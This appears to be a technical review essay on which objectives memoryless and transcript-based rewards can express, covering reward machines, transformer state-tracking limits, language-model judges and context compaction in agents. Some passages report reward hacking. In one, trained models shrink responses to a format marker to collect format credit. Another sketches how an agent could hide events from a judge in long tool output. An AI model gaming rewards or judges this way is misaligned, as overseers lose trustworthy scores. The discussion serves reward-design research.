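Their proof compares two environments that look the same to the learner, and it carries over to the docks. In one environment, dock a is reliable, but each night at dock b has a one in 10,000 chance of leaving the vacuum somewhere it must alternate forever. In the other, the docks swap roles. In either environment, a learner that observes 1,000 nights has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no accident. It then can't tell which dock is risky, yet over an endless run the risky dock leads to failure with certainty, so no policy does well in both environments. Observing more nights doesn't solve the problem, because the accident probability could be smaller. A longer memory doesn't help either, because nothing the learner has observed shows which dock is risky.

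Alur and colleagues report a theorem by Yang, Littman and Carbin that extends the result well beyond safety. An objective in linear temporal logic has a bounded learning algorithm only if some fixed number of initial steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. No number of initial steps is enough to determine whether a run settles on a dock.

A weaker guarantee is possible. Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm eventually learns an optimal policy for every objective in linear temporal logic, and Le and colleagues showed that their series of discounted problems does. Round k uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, allows an error of 1/k, and fails with probability at most 1/k². These probabilities add up to less than 1.65, so only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on, every successful round produces an optimal policy. The learner cannot tell when it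 has reached that round.

### Learning without restarts

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* studies the same objective with the more practical aim of letting an agent learn during a single uninterrupted run. As with the petrol-station machine, the guarantees of standard average-reward algorithms don't hold for the paper's automaton for this objective. Once the automaton commits to one of the two options, it can't reach the accepting state for the other. An agent that explores the wrong option can therefore get stuck, even if the environment would let it recover.

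The paper adds an action that resets the automaton to its starting state. The agent receives one point for every accepting step and a penalty for every reset. Resetting is harmless for objectives like this one, because nothing early in a run can prevent the run from satisfying the objective later. If the penalty is large enough, any positional policy on the product that maximises average reward also maximises the probability of success. How large it must be depends on how rarely a policy can reset while still resetting infinitely often, which depends on the unknown environment.

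This method uses average reward and an automaton that reads only labels, but it is consistent with the result of Alur and colleagues because it requires that the agent can get from any state of the environment to any other. In such an environment, the best probability of satisfying one of these objectives is either 0 or 1, so the agent never faces a choice like the one between 0.9 and 0.99.

In experiments, the paper's method did better than two earlier ones when the agent had to learn without restarts. The researchers tried 200 random combinations of settings for each method on each task, training for 10 million steps with each. On many tasks, no combination worked for the earlier methods, while the new method had at least one that found an optimal policy on every task. When the earlier methods were allowed to restart and all settings were tuned by hand, the results were mixed. The new method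 took about 1 second on one small task where the others took 10 and 20 seconds, but about 16 seconds on a larger task where they took 3.

The guarantee covers only positional policies on the product. The paper shows why with an example in which the agent must stay in one state forever. An agent that leaves and resets at ever-longer intervals fails this requirement but earns the same average reward as one that stays. The algorithm in the experiments never considers such policies, because it learns a positional policy from one stored value for each combination of product state and action. An agent that chooses its actions from a growing transcript isn't restricted to positional policies, so the guarantee doesn't extend to it.

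## Scoring a language model's finished response

A run of the charging-dock task never ends, so its record is never complete. A language model's response, however, ends after a limited number of tokens, and a grader can read all of it before scoring it. The "moot" argument succeeds here because any score on a finished response counts as a memoryless reward, even one that no reward on smaller states could match. Only objectives that depend on how the model behaves across many responses remain out of reach.

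### Generating text as a decision process

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* sets out the standard description, in which the state is the transcript so far and each action adds one token to it. The current state and the action fully determine the next state, so the only randomness comes from the prompt and the model's sampling. The response ends when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token, and developers set a maximum length to make sure it ends. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is the score of the whole response, and there is no discounting.

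Suppose the prompt asks for 7 × 8 and the model produces "56", then the end token. The token "56" gets a reward of 0 and the end token gets 1. If the model produces "54" instead, the end token gets 0. The end token's reward can differ because the state at that step includes the earlier token.

*CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes another common formulation, which treats the whole response as one action and the prompt as the only state, so a run lasts a single step. The two formulations give the same objective for a single response. Because the model generates every token, it can produce any probability distribution over finished responses, so a policy is a choice of distribution for each prompt.

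### Every score on finished transcripts is a memoryless reward

Let F be any rule that gives each finished transcript a number between two fixed bounds. For an unfinished transcript s and a next token a, define the reward as

r(s, a) = F(sa) if adding a finishes the transcript, and 0 otherwise.

This reward depends only on the current state and action, so it is Markov. Each run finishes exactly once, so the rewards along a run add up to F of the finished transcript. Every policy's expected return therefore equals its expected score, so the reward ranks all policies exactly as the expected score does, which is more than a faithful translation requires.

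The bounds on F ensure that the averages exist. With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, there are only finitely many transcripts, so every score satisfies them. Discounting makes no difference, because the designer can count the tokens in the transcript and scale up the final reward to compensate.

The proof relies on two different pasts never leading to the same transcript. It would also work if a tool or a user added text at random, since the transcript would still record what they added. But it requires that every run end and that F depend only on what the transcript contains.

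### Two answers that must differ

Abel and colleagues compare their two-step task, in which the agent must use each action exactly once, to XOR ("exclusive or"), the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Suppose a language model must give different answers to two yes-or-no questions, asked in turn. If the reward depends only on the current question and answer, it cannot favour both acceptable transcripts, as the arithmetic in the first section shows.

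A score on the finished transcript can be 1 for "yes, no" and "no, yes", and 0 for "yes, yes" and "no, no". A deterministic policy consists of three choices: the first answer, the second answer after a "yes", and the second answer after a "no". Of the eight possible policies, four give two different answers and earn 1, and the other four repeat their first answer and earn 0. A model that picks its first answer at random and then gives the opposite answer also earns 1, as it should.

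Another possible remedy, besides memory, is to use several memoryless rewards together. Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that this can single out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For the two questions, one reward could count the yeses and another the noes, and the designer could require an expected total of at least one for each. Among policies that fix one answer per question, only the two acceptable ones meet both requirements. But a model that tosses a fair coin for each answer also meets them, since it averages one "yes" and one "no", and it gives the same answer twice in half of its runs. Language models usually sample their tokens, so a single reward that depends on both answers is safer here.

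Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify what memory changes. They list five conditions on a designer's preferences that together are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward, in a setting where the discount may vary from step to step. The first four are the classical axioms of expected-utility theory:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal.
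- Transitivity: the preferences contain no cycles.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this remains true when each is mixed with the same chance of a third option.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The options here are probability distributions over histories. Under the fifth condition, adding the same first step to two histories may weaken or remove the designer's preference between them, but can't reverse it. The two-question example violates this condition because "no" is the better second answer after "yes" but the worse one after "no".

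The first four conditions hold exactly when we can assign each history a number so that the expected value of these numbers ranks all the distributions. For finished responses, the number is a transcript score, and the proof above turns it into a reward. Memory therefore removes the need for the fifth condition, but the other four are still required.

### Objectives that are not averages over transcripts

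Under a transcript reward, a policy's value is the average score of the transcripts it produces. If a policy chooses between two transcripts at random, its value must lie between their scores. Some objectives do not have this property.

Suppose a model can give two possible responses to a prompt. The first scores 1 on one goal and 0 on another, and the second scores 0 and 1. The designer wants to maximise the lower of the two expected scores. If the model always gives the same response, the lower expected score is 0. If it chooses between them with a fair coin, both expected scores are 0.5, which is the highest the lower score can be.

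Suppose a transcript reward assigns the two responses any numbers u and v. The coin toss has an expected reward of (u + v)/2, which can't exceed the larger of u and v. At least one of the pure choices is therefore optimal under the reward, although both are worse than the coin toss for the designer's objective. If u equals v, every policy is optimal, including the coin toss. So no transcript reward is faithful to this objective, however much of the transcript the grader reads.

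The example violates independence. The two pure choices are equally good, so mixing each evenly with the second response should give equally good results. But mixing the first response with the second gives the coin toss, which has a value of 0.5, while mixing the second with itself gives the second response, which has a value of 0.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a general version for tasks with several reward functions. A single Markov reward can rank all policies as the designer does only if the designer's ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Their explanation is that the best choice may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. A reward with memory could track those amounts, but it would not solve the problem in the example above, where the agent makes one choice with no relevant past.

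Skalse and Abate discuss four objectives of this kind:

- MaxMin maximises the lowest expected reward, as in the example.
- MaxSat counts how many expected rewards reach their thresholds. With both thresholds at 0.5, the coin toss reaches two and each pure choice reaches one.
- ConSat maximises one expected reward while keeping another above a threshold. If the first goal must average at least 0.5, the coin toss is again the unique best policy.
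- LexMax puts the rewards in strict order of priority and uses later ones only to break ties.

The example shows that no transcript reward is faithful to the first three in general, but one can be faithful to LexMax. Suppose safety comes before helpfulness, safety scores are multiples of 0.1, and helpfulness lies between 0 and 1. A transcript reward of 11 times the safety score plus the helpfulness score is faithful, because the smallest difference in safety is worth 1.1 points, which is more than any difference in helpfulness. But this reward doesn't rank all policies correctly. A policy that loses 0.1 of safety in one response out of 100 loses only 0.011 points on average, and a small gain in average helpfulness can outweigh that loss.

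Skalse and Abate require the correct ranking of all policies because, in complex environments, training rarely finds the best policy. LexMax also fails that standard, with or without memory.

Researchers use such objectives to train language models. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue that one reward model fitted to many people's preferences does not capture the differences between them. They learn several reward models and maximise the lowest expected score. They tested this method on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. According to *MPO* (2025), training with several competing rewards is unstable and expensive. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes constrained training, with one main objective and limits on others, as widely studied. But *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix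 Policies* (2026) reports that the usual workaround in practice is a weighted sum.

A weighted sum can't exactly enforce a limit on an average. In the ConSat example, equal weights give both responses the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor keeping the first goal at 0.5. With any other weights, always giving the same response maximizes the reward. Primal-dual methods address this by adjusting the weights during training according to how well the current policy meets the limit. The reward for a response then depends on how the model has been answering in general, which isn't recorded in that response's transcript.

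The designer can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the objective slightly. If every response should do reasonably well on both goals, the designer can score each transcript by the lower of its two scores, and the objective is then an ordinary average of those transcript scores. A third response scoring (0.4, 0.4) would get 0.4 and beat both of the others, as well as the coin toss between them, which gets 0. Under MaxMin, the coin toss would still win with 0.5. The right objective depends on whether each response has to serve both goals or the goals only have to balance out over many responses.

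### Attitudes to risk

A designer might prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or nothing, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 points on average. Economists model this caution by applying a function that flattens out, such as a square root, to the total. Skalse and Abate proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, a Markov reward can't in general reproduce such a transformation. The only transformations of the return it can always reproduce are multiplying by a positive factor and adding a constant.

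Memory fixes this problem. Suppose a run begins with a chance award of 0 or 100 points, and the agent then chooses between the certain 5 points and the gamble. The designer values a run by the square root of its total. After an award of 0, the certain option is worth more (2.24 against 1.66), but after an award of 100, the gamble is worth slightly more (about 10.27 against 10.25). If the state at the second step doesn't include the award, no memoryless reward can favour the certain option after 0 and the gamble after 100. A transcript reward can do this by giving the square root of the total at the end.

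Skalse and Abate acknowledge this exception, noting that any transformation is possible in a tree-shaped process, where each state has only one history. A process whose states are transcripts has this shape. They give the exception little weight because the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the resulting reward would not carry over to another environment. This objection is reasonable if the designer has to assign rewards to states one by one. With transcripts, the designer can instead use a single formula, the square root of the total recorded points. It requires no transition probabilities and works in any environment whose transcripts record the points.

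Penalising variance is harder. Suppose the designer values a policy by its average total minus 4 times the variance. Always scoring 0 is worth 0, always scoring 1 is worth 1, and a fair coin toss between them is worth 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5. Any transcript reward values the coin toss at the average of the other two policies' values. That average can't be lower than both, so no transcript reward ranks the three policies correctly.

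Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If the penalty on variance is large enough, the agent should add the other number, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the failure of memoryless rewards here to their fifth condition, and say that adding history to the state overcomes it. They are right about the best policy, but the coin toss shows that a variance penalty can also violate independence.

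A faithful transcript reward does exist if the designer knows m, the average total under the best policy. Let x be the total for a run and λ the size of the penalty. The reward is

x − λ(x − m)².

The average squared distance from any fixed number is at least the variance. A policy's expected reward is therefore never higher than its value to the designer, and for the best policy the two are equal. So any policy that maximises the reward is also best for the designer. But m depends on the environment, so this reward, unlike the square root, doesn't carry over from one environment to another.

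### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate's third class, which they call modal tasks, concerns what is possible as well as what happens. Their main example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent must always have a way back, even if it never uses it. They proved that an ordinary Markov reward can express such a task in any single environment, because a designer who knows the environment can work out which states have a way back. Except in trivial cases, no single reward expresses the task in every environment.

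A transcript doesn't solve this problem, because it records what happened and not everything that could have happened. Suppose a coding agent deletes a file without checking for a backup. The agent can restore the file only if a backup exists, but the transcript is the same either way, so any reward based on the transcript gives the same score. If the agent had looked for a backup first, the transcript would show whether there was one, and the score could depend on that. Memory helps with modal tasks only to the extent that the agent has gathered evidence about what is possible.

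Skalse and Abate sketch a different solution, which they did not implement. The agent would also learn to estimate how well it could perform another task, such as returning to the start, from each state. The main reward would depend on that estimate.

When a model writes a single text response without tools, the environment is fully known, since each action just adds a token. A designer can therefore express modal tasks without any evidence from the transcript.

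The table summarises what transcript rewards can do for each kind of objective.

| Objective | Can a transcript reward rank all policies correctly? | Can it make only the best policies optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers that must differ | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted sum of several goals | Yes | Yes |
| Strict priorities (LexMax) | Not in general | Yes, with a large enough weight |
| Lowest expected score, or limits on averages | Not in general | Not in general |
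| Square root of the total | Yes | Yes |
| Average total minus a variance penalty | Not in general | Yes, if the designer knows the best policy's average |
| Keeping an option open (modal) | Only in a known environment | Only in a known environment |

### Expressible but hard to learn

The proof about transcript scores may seem too easy, because if every score is a memoryless reward, a developer learns very little about a score from hearing it called "expressible". Bowling and colleagues similarly note that a reward based on the full history makes the reward hypothesis hold "trivially", and they warn that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. A grader can usually hold a single response in full, so computing its score is often manageable, though learning from that score may not be.

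In a small decision process, an agent returns to the same states many times, and what it learns on one visit helps on the next. When the state is a transcript, it gets longer with every token, so a run visits each state at most once, and most possible transcripts never occur in training.

The two-question task can be extended to 20 questions, with a score of 1 if the number of yeses is odd. There are then 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible sequences of answers before the last question, and the right final answer depends on every earlier answer. An agent that learns separately for each transcript would have to try nearly every sequence. After 10,000 runs it would have seen less than 2 percent of them, and a network that fits all of those runs could still be wrong on the other sequences. The task needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the number of yeses so far is odd or even. An agent that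 receives this bit as part of its state could learn the task quickly.

Some scores provide no training signal. Suppose a response scores 1 if it is exactly a secret 20-token passphrase and 0 otherwise. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of that length. A common training method samples several responses to the same prompt and adjusts the model based on how far each score is from the group's average. If every response scores 0, these differences are all 0 and the reward doesn't change the model.

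*Hista and Numca* provides some evidence on how well networks generalise across transcripts. Some training methods use a critic, a second network that estimates the expected final reward from an unfinished response. The researchers tested critics on about 5,000 partial solutions to roughly 1,000 maths problems. A language model finished each partial solution 20 times, and the average reward served as the reference value. On unseen problems, the better of two critics had an average error of 0.161. Using the average score of 40 sampled solutions to the same problem as the estimate gave an error of 0.164, so the critic had learned almost nothing about how promising one partial solution was compared with another.

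Training and testing the critic on the same data lowered its error only to 0.152. The model was small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and averages of 20 attempts are noisy, so these numbers may understate what a critic can learn.

Grouping similar transcripts improved the estimates by ignoring some of the differences between them. One method pools partial solutions that contain the same numbers, which reduced the error on maths problems to 0.136. But on science questions, where numbers are less informative, its error was 0.217, compared with 0.215 for the simple average. A second method compares the model's internal representations of the partial solutions, and the paper reports that it beat the simple average in every subject tested.

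Training may not produce the right behaviour even when the reward favours it. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths questions with images, using a reward that included credit for following a required format. With two of the training methods they tried, the responses shrank to almost nothing, for example just the marker that opens the model's reasoning, and earned format credit without solving the problem. A correct answer in the right format would presumably have scored higher. The collapse did not occur when they limited how far each update could change the model, so they suggest that overly large updates were the likely cause.

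## Networks that receive the whole history but must work out what matters in it

A score on a finished transcript can express almost any rule about the past, but a network still has to apply the rule. The agent must work out from its transcript which action earns the score, and if a language model does the grading, it must work out whether the transcript meets the rule. An uncut transcript stores everything either of them needs, but a network can be good at storing the past and still be poor at computing a reward machine's state from it.

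### Searching for an event or tracking a state

Suppose a coding agent works on a server with a switch that toggles maintenance mode. The mode starts off, and the log records each press but not the resulting mode. The agent loses a point if it deploys code while the mode is on, so before deploying it must determine whether the number of presses so far is odd or even, which computer scientists call parity. One bit of memory is enough to track parity, as in the task with 20 yes-or-no questions. The full log also determines the answer, but no single line contains it, and missing any one press gives the wrong mode.

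If the log instead records the new mode after each press, the latest entry is enough. The two logs hold the same information, since anyone who knows the starting mode can convert one into the other. The second is easier to use because the server has already worked out the current mode.

In the petrol-station and charging-docks examples, a network can work out the machine's state by searching the record for one or two events, without following every event in order. The petrol-station machine's state depends on whether the record contains a visit and, if so, whether it contains a second. If the designer of the docks reward knows which transitions are possible, the docks machine's state depends on the latest choice and on whether the vacuum has ever switched. Parity is harder because its state depends on every press.

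### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads all the items in its input in parallel and combines them by attention, which takes weighted averages over the items. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and updates an internal state of fixed size after each, much as an automaton does. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in partially observable decision processes, where the agent sees only part of the state and must infer the rest from its history.

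They first showed that such processes can contain any finite automaton. The hidden state consists of the automaton's state and the current symbol, and the agent sees only the symbol. Symbols arrive at random until an end marker appears. The agent must then say whether the automaton accepts the string, and earns one point if it is right. An agent that can solve every process of this kind can therefore compute what any finite automaton computes.

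A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of operations in sequence, however long its input. Lu and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that a transformer with realistic numerical precision can compute only what circuits in the class TC⁰ can compute, and the depth of these circuits does not grow with the input. The class NC¹, which contains TC⁰, allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most researchers believe that NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. Some finite automata are as hard as any problem in NC¹. If most researchers are right, then for any fixed number of layers and any width that grows only polynomially with the input, there is an input length at which no transformer can compute the answer for these automata.

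Their example of such an automaton amounts to tracking a marker as it moves among five places. One symbol moves the marker to the next place in a ring of all five. The other moves it to the next place in a ring of the first four, or leaves it where it is if it is on the fifth. The task is to decide whether the marker ends where it started. Parity is easier, and TC⁰ circuits can compute it, so the limit on depth does not rule parity out. Lu and colleagues knew of no benchmark with discrete states that was as hard as the marker problem. They judged that most memory benchmarks test only whether an agent can recall a few past items, which transformers do well.

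A second limit concerns length. The weights in an average add up to 1, and in a network with fixed parameters no weight can exceed another by more than a constant factor. Each of n items therefore has a weight of roughly 1/n, and changing one item changes the network's output by an amount of that order. But changing one symbol always reverses parity. If the network converts its output smoothly into action probabilities, two long strings that differ in one symbol will lead to almost the same probabilities, even though their correct answers are opposite.

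This theorem is weaker than it first appears. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can escape it by always taking the highest-scoring action, because even a tiny difference in scores decides the answer. The theorem also covers tasks that need only recall, such as checking whether the first and last symbols match, so it doesn't distinguish storing information from computing with it.

### Experiments with small networks

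The experiments distinguish the two abilities better. Lu and colleagues trained three kinds of network from scratch: a small transformer, a standard recurrent network called an LSTM, and a newer recurrent network called an LRU, whose internal state changes linearly. All three learned the automaton tasks when the strings were short. With longer strings, the transformer learned to match the first and last symbols reasonably well, but it did worse than the LSTM on parity and worst of the three on the marker problem. Making the transformer larger barely helped.

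The networks' internal representations may explain why. On parity, the recurrent networks' representations grouped histories by the automaton's true state. The transformer's representations depended almost entirely on the current symbol until the end marker appeared, when it had to process the whole string at once. Lu and colleagues compare this to memorising the strings. They also trained the networks on strings of up to 25 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 57. The LSTM performed best on the longer strings, and the transformer failed on them even when it only had to match two symbols.

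Eight tasks with simulated robots gave a similar result. The agent saw either positions or velocities and had to infer the other from its history. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, the transformer averaged 39, the LSTM 75 and the LRU 88. When the agents saw both, the averages were 135, 140 and 140, so hiding information caused most of the gap. Lu and colleagues write that both recurrent networks beat the transformer on all eight tasks, but in their scores only the LRU did, and the LSTM did worse than the transformer on three.

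The ranking changed when the agent only had to remember something. In one task, the agent sees a signal at the start of a corridor and must turn in the matching direction at the end. Only the transformer solved the task with the longest corridor. The LSTM did poorly on such tasks because recurrent networks of its type tend to lose information over long intervals. The LRU did best on a harder memory task that also rewarded the agent for collecting apples.

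These networks were tiny by the standards of language models. The transformers had one or two layers and no earlier training on text, and they had to act immediately after reading each observation. The results show that a network can have the whole history and still fail to learn the state, but not how often this happens in large language models.

### Writing the state down

A language model can write intermediate reasoning before it answers, and each token it writes becomes part of its input. In the maintenance example, the model can go through the log and write the new mode after each press. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next press, so the work per entry stays small. The network runs through all its layers again for every token, so the number of sequential steps grows with the number of presses, and the limit on depth no longer applies. The same method works for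 any finite automaton, including the one with the marker, because the model only has to look up the next state in a finite table.

The method requires great accuracy on long records. Suppose each entry has an independent probability ε of recording the wrong change. Two such errors cancel out, so after n presses the final mode is right with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in 1,000, the model gets the mode right after 1,000 presses only about 57 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. With an error rate of one in 10,000, it is right about 91 percent of the time. The model also has to find each press in the log without skipping or repeating any.

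A model can reduce this work by noting the mode each time it presses the switch, so that it later needs only the latest note. But at that point it must be able to predict that the mode will matter. The designer of a reward machine chooses its states based on the objective, but a model that hasn't been given the objective may write down many facts and leave out the one that the reward depends on.

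### Giving the agent the automaton's state

A recurrent network can represent any finite automaton, so the theoretical limits on transformers don't apply to it. Comparing the network with an agent that receives the automaton's state directly therefore tests only whether the network can learn the state.

*DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) made this comparison in a grid world modelled on Minecraft. In a typical task, the agent must visit a pickaxe and a gem in either order, then go to a door, and never step on lava. It observes its current position, as coordinates or as an image, but not which items it has visited. One agent had a recurrent network that read the history. A second received the state of a correct reward machine. A third, which the paper calls a neurosymbolic reward machine, was given the automaton but had to learn from the rewards what a pickaxe or lava looks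 like. All three used the same learning algorithm.

When the reward gave points for each step of progress through the automaton, the agent with the correct machine always reached the maximum of 100, and the agent with the neurosymbolic reward machine came close. The recurrent agent scored lower, especially in tasks with forbidden items. All three agents received the same reward, which already depended on the automaton's state, so the difference in scores came from the agents and not from missing memory in the reward.

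Much of the advantage disappeared when the reward distinguished only success, failure and everything else. In tasks without forbidden items, the agent with the correct machine reached about 70 to 80 points and then got worse, while the neurosymbolic reward machine did only slightly better than the recurrent agent. In tasks with forbidden items, the agents with machines ended at about 0. They had learned to avoid the forbidden items but not to reach the others. The machine's state records how much of the task an agent has done, but this doesn't help if the agent almost never completes the task by chance and so almost never receives the reward.

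In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) instead gave a network a window of the last 100 states. In one of their tasks, a robot must visit two offices in order and then return to its starting point, with rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for the three stages. They expected 100 states to be enough, but the network did poorly. Agents that received the reward machine's state did well, though not optimally, in the same continuous environments. These agents reached the optimum in grid versions of the office tasks, but the competing learner there had no memory.

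Two differences besides memory may have contributed to this gap. Test runs could last 500 steps, so if a robot wandered, its visit to the first office could fall outside the 100-step window. The machine-based methods also learned more from each step, because they used it to update their estimates for every state of the machine, including states the robot was not in.

Krug and Neider also describe a method that learns the machine, so the designer doesn't have to supply it. The method starts with a one-state machine and compares the rewards it predicts with those the environment gives. After each mismatch, a solver finds the smallest machine that agrees with all the mismatched runs so far. This method also reached the optimum in the grid tasks.

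Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, likewise removed the need to supply the automaton. Their network learns both the automaton and the meaning of its symbols by predicting rewards, and it passes the estimated state to the agent. In the same kind of grid world, this agent generally did better than recurrent agents, most clearly in tasks with forbidden items. Dewidar and Umili suggest that forbidden items are easier to learn about because stepping on one brings an immediate penalty. Performance differed little whether the learned automaton had 5 states or 30, but the network was given the correct number of symbols. Part of the advantage over recurrent agents may come from the extra training in predicting rewards.

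Umili and colleagues also tested networks that label each frame of surveillance video as showing two people meeting, moving together or neither. A supplied automaton described how these events follow from simpler activities such as walking. Scores combined precision and recall, with a maximum of 1. At its best learning rate, the network with the automaton scored 0.85 on the test videos, against 0.78 for a transformer and 0.56 for an LSTM. The transformer's score, taken from the paper's table, contradicts the statement in its text that no network without an automaton exceeded 0.75.

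The network with the automaton has only a small lead over the transformer for a test with three videos, and the lead depends on the learning rate. At the lowest of the three rates, the transformer scored higher, with 0.78 against 0.73. The transformer fitted the eight training videos almost perfectly, so its main difficulty was generalising from so few examples. With more data, the supplied automaton might matter less.

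### When the labels are wrong

A reward machine needs information about which events have occurred. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) got this information from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The model checked for individual events, such as a drawer being open, and a reward machine tracked progress. In a competing method, the same model judged whether the whole task was complete, and the agent received a reward if the answer was yes.

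The table shows success rates for five of the twelve tasks. In the second column of numbers, the machine treats every label as correct. In the third, it keeps a probability for each of its states and accounts for how often the model makes each kind of mistake. The last column uses correct labels.

| Task | Model judges the whole task | Machine trusts the labels | Machine allows for errors | Machine has correct labels |
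|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three coloured triangles in order (grid) | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pick up three coloured boxes in order (3D) | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Put a cube in a drawer (robot arm) | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Open a drawer and a window (robot arm) | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock a drawer and a window (robot arm) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The machine greatly improved performance on most tasks, but memory explains only part of the improvement. The methods differed in both reward and memory, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. In the grid and 3D tasks, the agents without a machine had recurrent networks, because the images did not show which objects they had already visited. In the robot-arm tasks, the images showed which steps were complete, so memory can't account for the gap between 0.02 and 0.87 on the cube task.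 That gap more likely arose because the model recognised single events more reliably than it judged whole tasks.

The drawer-and-window task shows how labelling errors can cancel the machine's advantage. If the model wrongly reports that the drawer is open, a machine that treats the report as correct moves forward, and a later correct label may not move it back. When labels were treated as correct, the agent succeeded 59 percent of the time, less often than the agent whose reward came from a judgement of the whole task. Allowing for labelling errors raised the success rate to 98 percent. This helped less when the agent had to close and lock both the drawer and the window, because the model was least reliable at recognising when they were closed.

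The correction depends on some human work. Parac and colleagues estimated the model's error rates from a set of runs with correct labels, and experts wrote the reward machines used for training. In a separate test, however, a language model produced an equivalent machine in 114 of 120 attempts.

### A model as the judge of a long transcript

When a language model grades an agent, the reward can depend only on the facts that the grader extracts from the history. If the grader overlooks a visit to the petrol station, that visit can't affect the score, even if the grader has the full transcript.

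Parac and colleagues measured something close to this with a method that asks a vision-language model to estimate progress in each image of a run. When the task was to reach a triangle and then a circle, the rank correlation between the model's estimates and the true order of the images was 0.54, where 1 is perfect. When they coloured visited objects yellow, so that each image showed what the agent had already done, the correlation rose to 0.88. When they split each run at the point where the agent reached the triangle and had the model assess the parts separately, it rose to 0.99. On a task that needed no memory, reaching either a red object or a triangle, splitting the question into parts made almost no difference, with scores of 0.93 and 0.94.

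The method shows the judge the images in random order, so this was not a test of a judge with a full record. Parac and colleagues justify the shuffling with earlier evidence that models tend to give later images higher scores just because they come later. Shuffling removes this bias, but it also removes the history that the judge needs. Colouring the objects or splitting the run restores the relevant part of that history.

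A simple model shows how missed events affect a reward. Suppose a judge reads a finished transcript of the petrol-station task and gives one point if it detects exactly one visit. It detects each visit independently with probability d and never counts a visit that didn't happen. A car that goes once has an expected score of d, and a car that goes twice has an expected score of 2d(1 − d). If d is 0.9, these scores are 0.9 and 0.18, so going once is best. If d is below 0.5, going twice scores higher than going once, and at 0.3 the best number of visits is three. If a judge detects a smaller share of events as transcripts get longer, the same scoring rule could favour a single visit in short runs but repeated visits in long ones.

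High average accuracy isn't enough if the agent can influence what the judge detects. Suppose the judge always detects a visit reported in plain words but never one buried in a long tool output. A car that makes one visit of each kind gets the full point, just like a car that visits only once. The reward is then unfaithful, even if buried visits are so rare before training that the judge seems almost perfect in tests.

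A judge can also report events that didn't happen. Suppose a developer splits a transcript into 200 parts, asks a model whether each part contains a forbidden action, and fails the run if any answer is yes. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent per part, the judge fails about 63 percent of the runs that contain no forbidden action. If one run in ten contains one such action and the judge detects it 95 percent of the time, only about 15 percent of the failed runs contain a forbidden action. Splitting the transcript makes each question easier, but the false-alarm rate per part has to fall as the number of parts grows, or the judge will fail more runs wrongly.

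Some rules can be checked without a model. If a tool log records every switch press or station visit in a fixed format, a short program can run the reward machine on the log and compute its state exactly, however long the log is. A model is necessary only when recognising the event requires interpretation, such as deciding whether the agent misled a user. Even then, the model can label individual events and a program can do the counting. The developer still needs correct labels for a sample of transcripts to estimate the model's error rates and to check whether those rates change once agents train against it.

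## Agents whose context is summarised or cut

Agents that work for hours often lose access to part of their history, unlike the networks in the previous section, which had all of it even when they failed to use it. A language model can take in only a limited number of tokens at a time, called its context window, and a long task can produce more than that. The software that runs the agent then replaces older parts of the transcript with a summary or a selection from them, which developers call context compaction. This removes the basis of the "moot" argument, because two different pasts can lead to the same summary, and the agent's current input no longer contains its whole past.

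### The agent loop and compaction

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the loop that most popular agents run. The software keeps a working record, which starts with the developer's instructions (the system prompt) and descriptions of the tools that the model can use. It then repeats five steps:

1. Add the user's message to the record.
2. If the record is too long, compact it.
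3. Send the record to the model and add the model's response.
4. If the response asks for tools, run them, add the results and return to step 2.
5. Otherwise, show the response to the user and wait for the next message.

In their example, a user asks OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix an error in a file. The model reads the file, finds the fault on line 42, patches it and runs the tests. The test output is so long that the history passes a threshold, so the software replaces the history with a summary written by the model. If the summary omits the test failures, the agent may not notice that its fix was incomplete. If it omits the user's request, the agent may lose track of its task.

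Some systems keep only part of the context, for example the most recent messages, instead of summarising it. Anthropic's Claude Code first tries measures that take less computation, such as shortening long tool outputs, and summarises only if these aren't enough.

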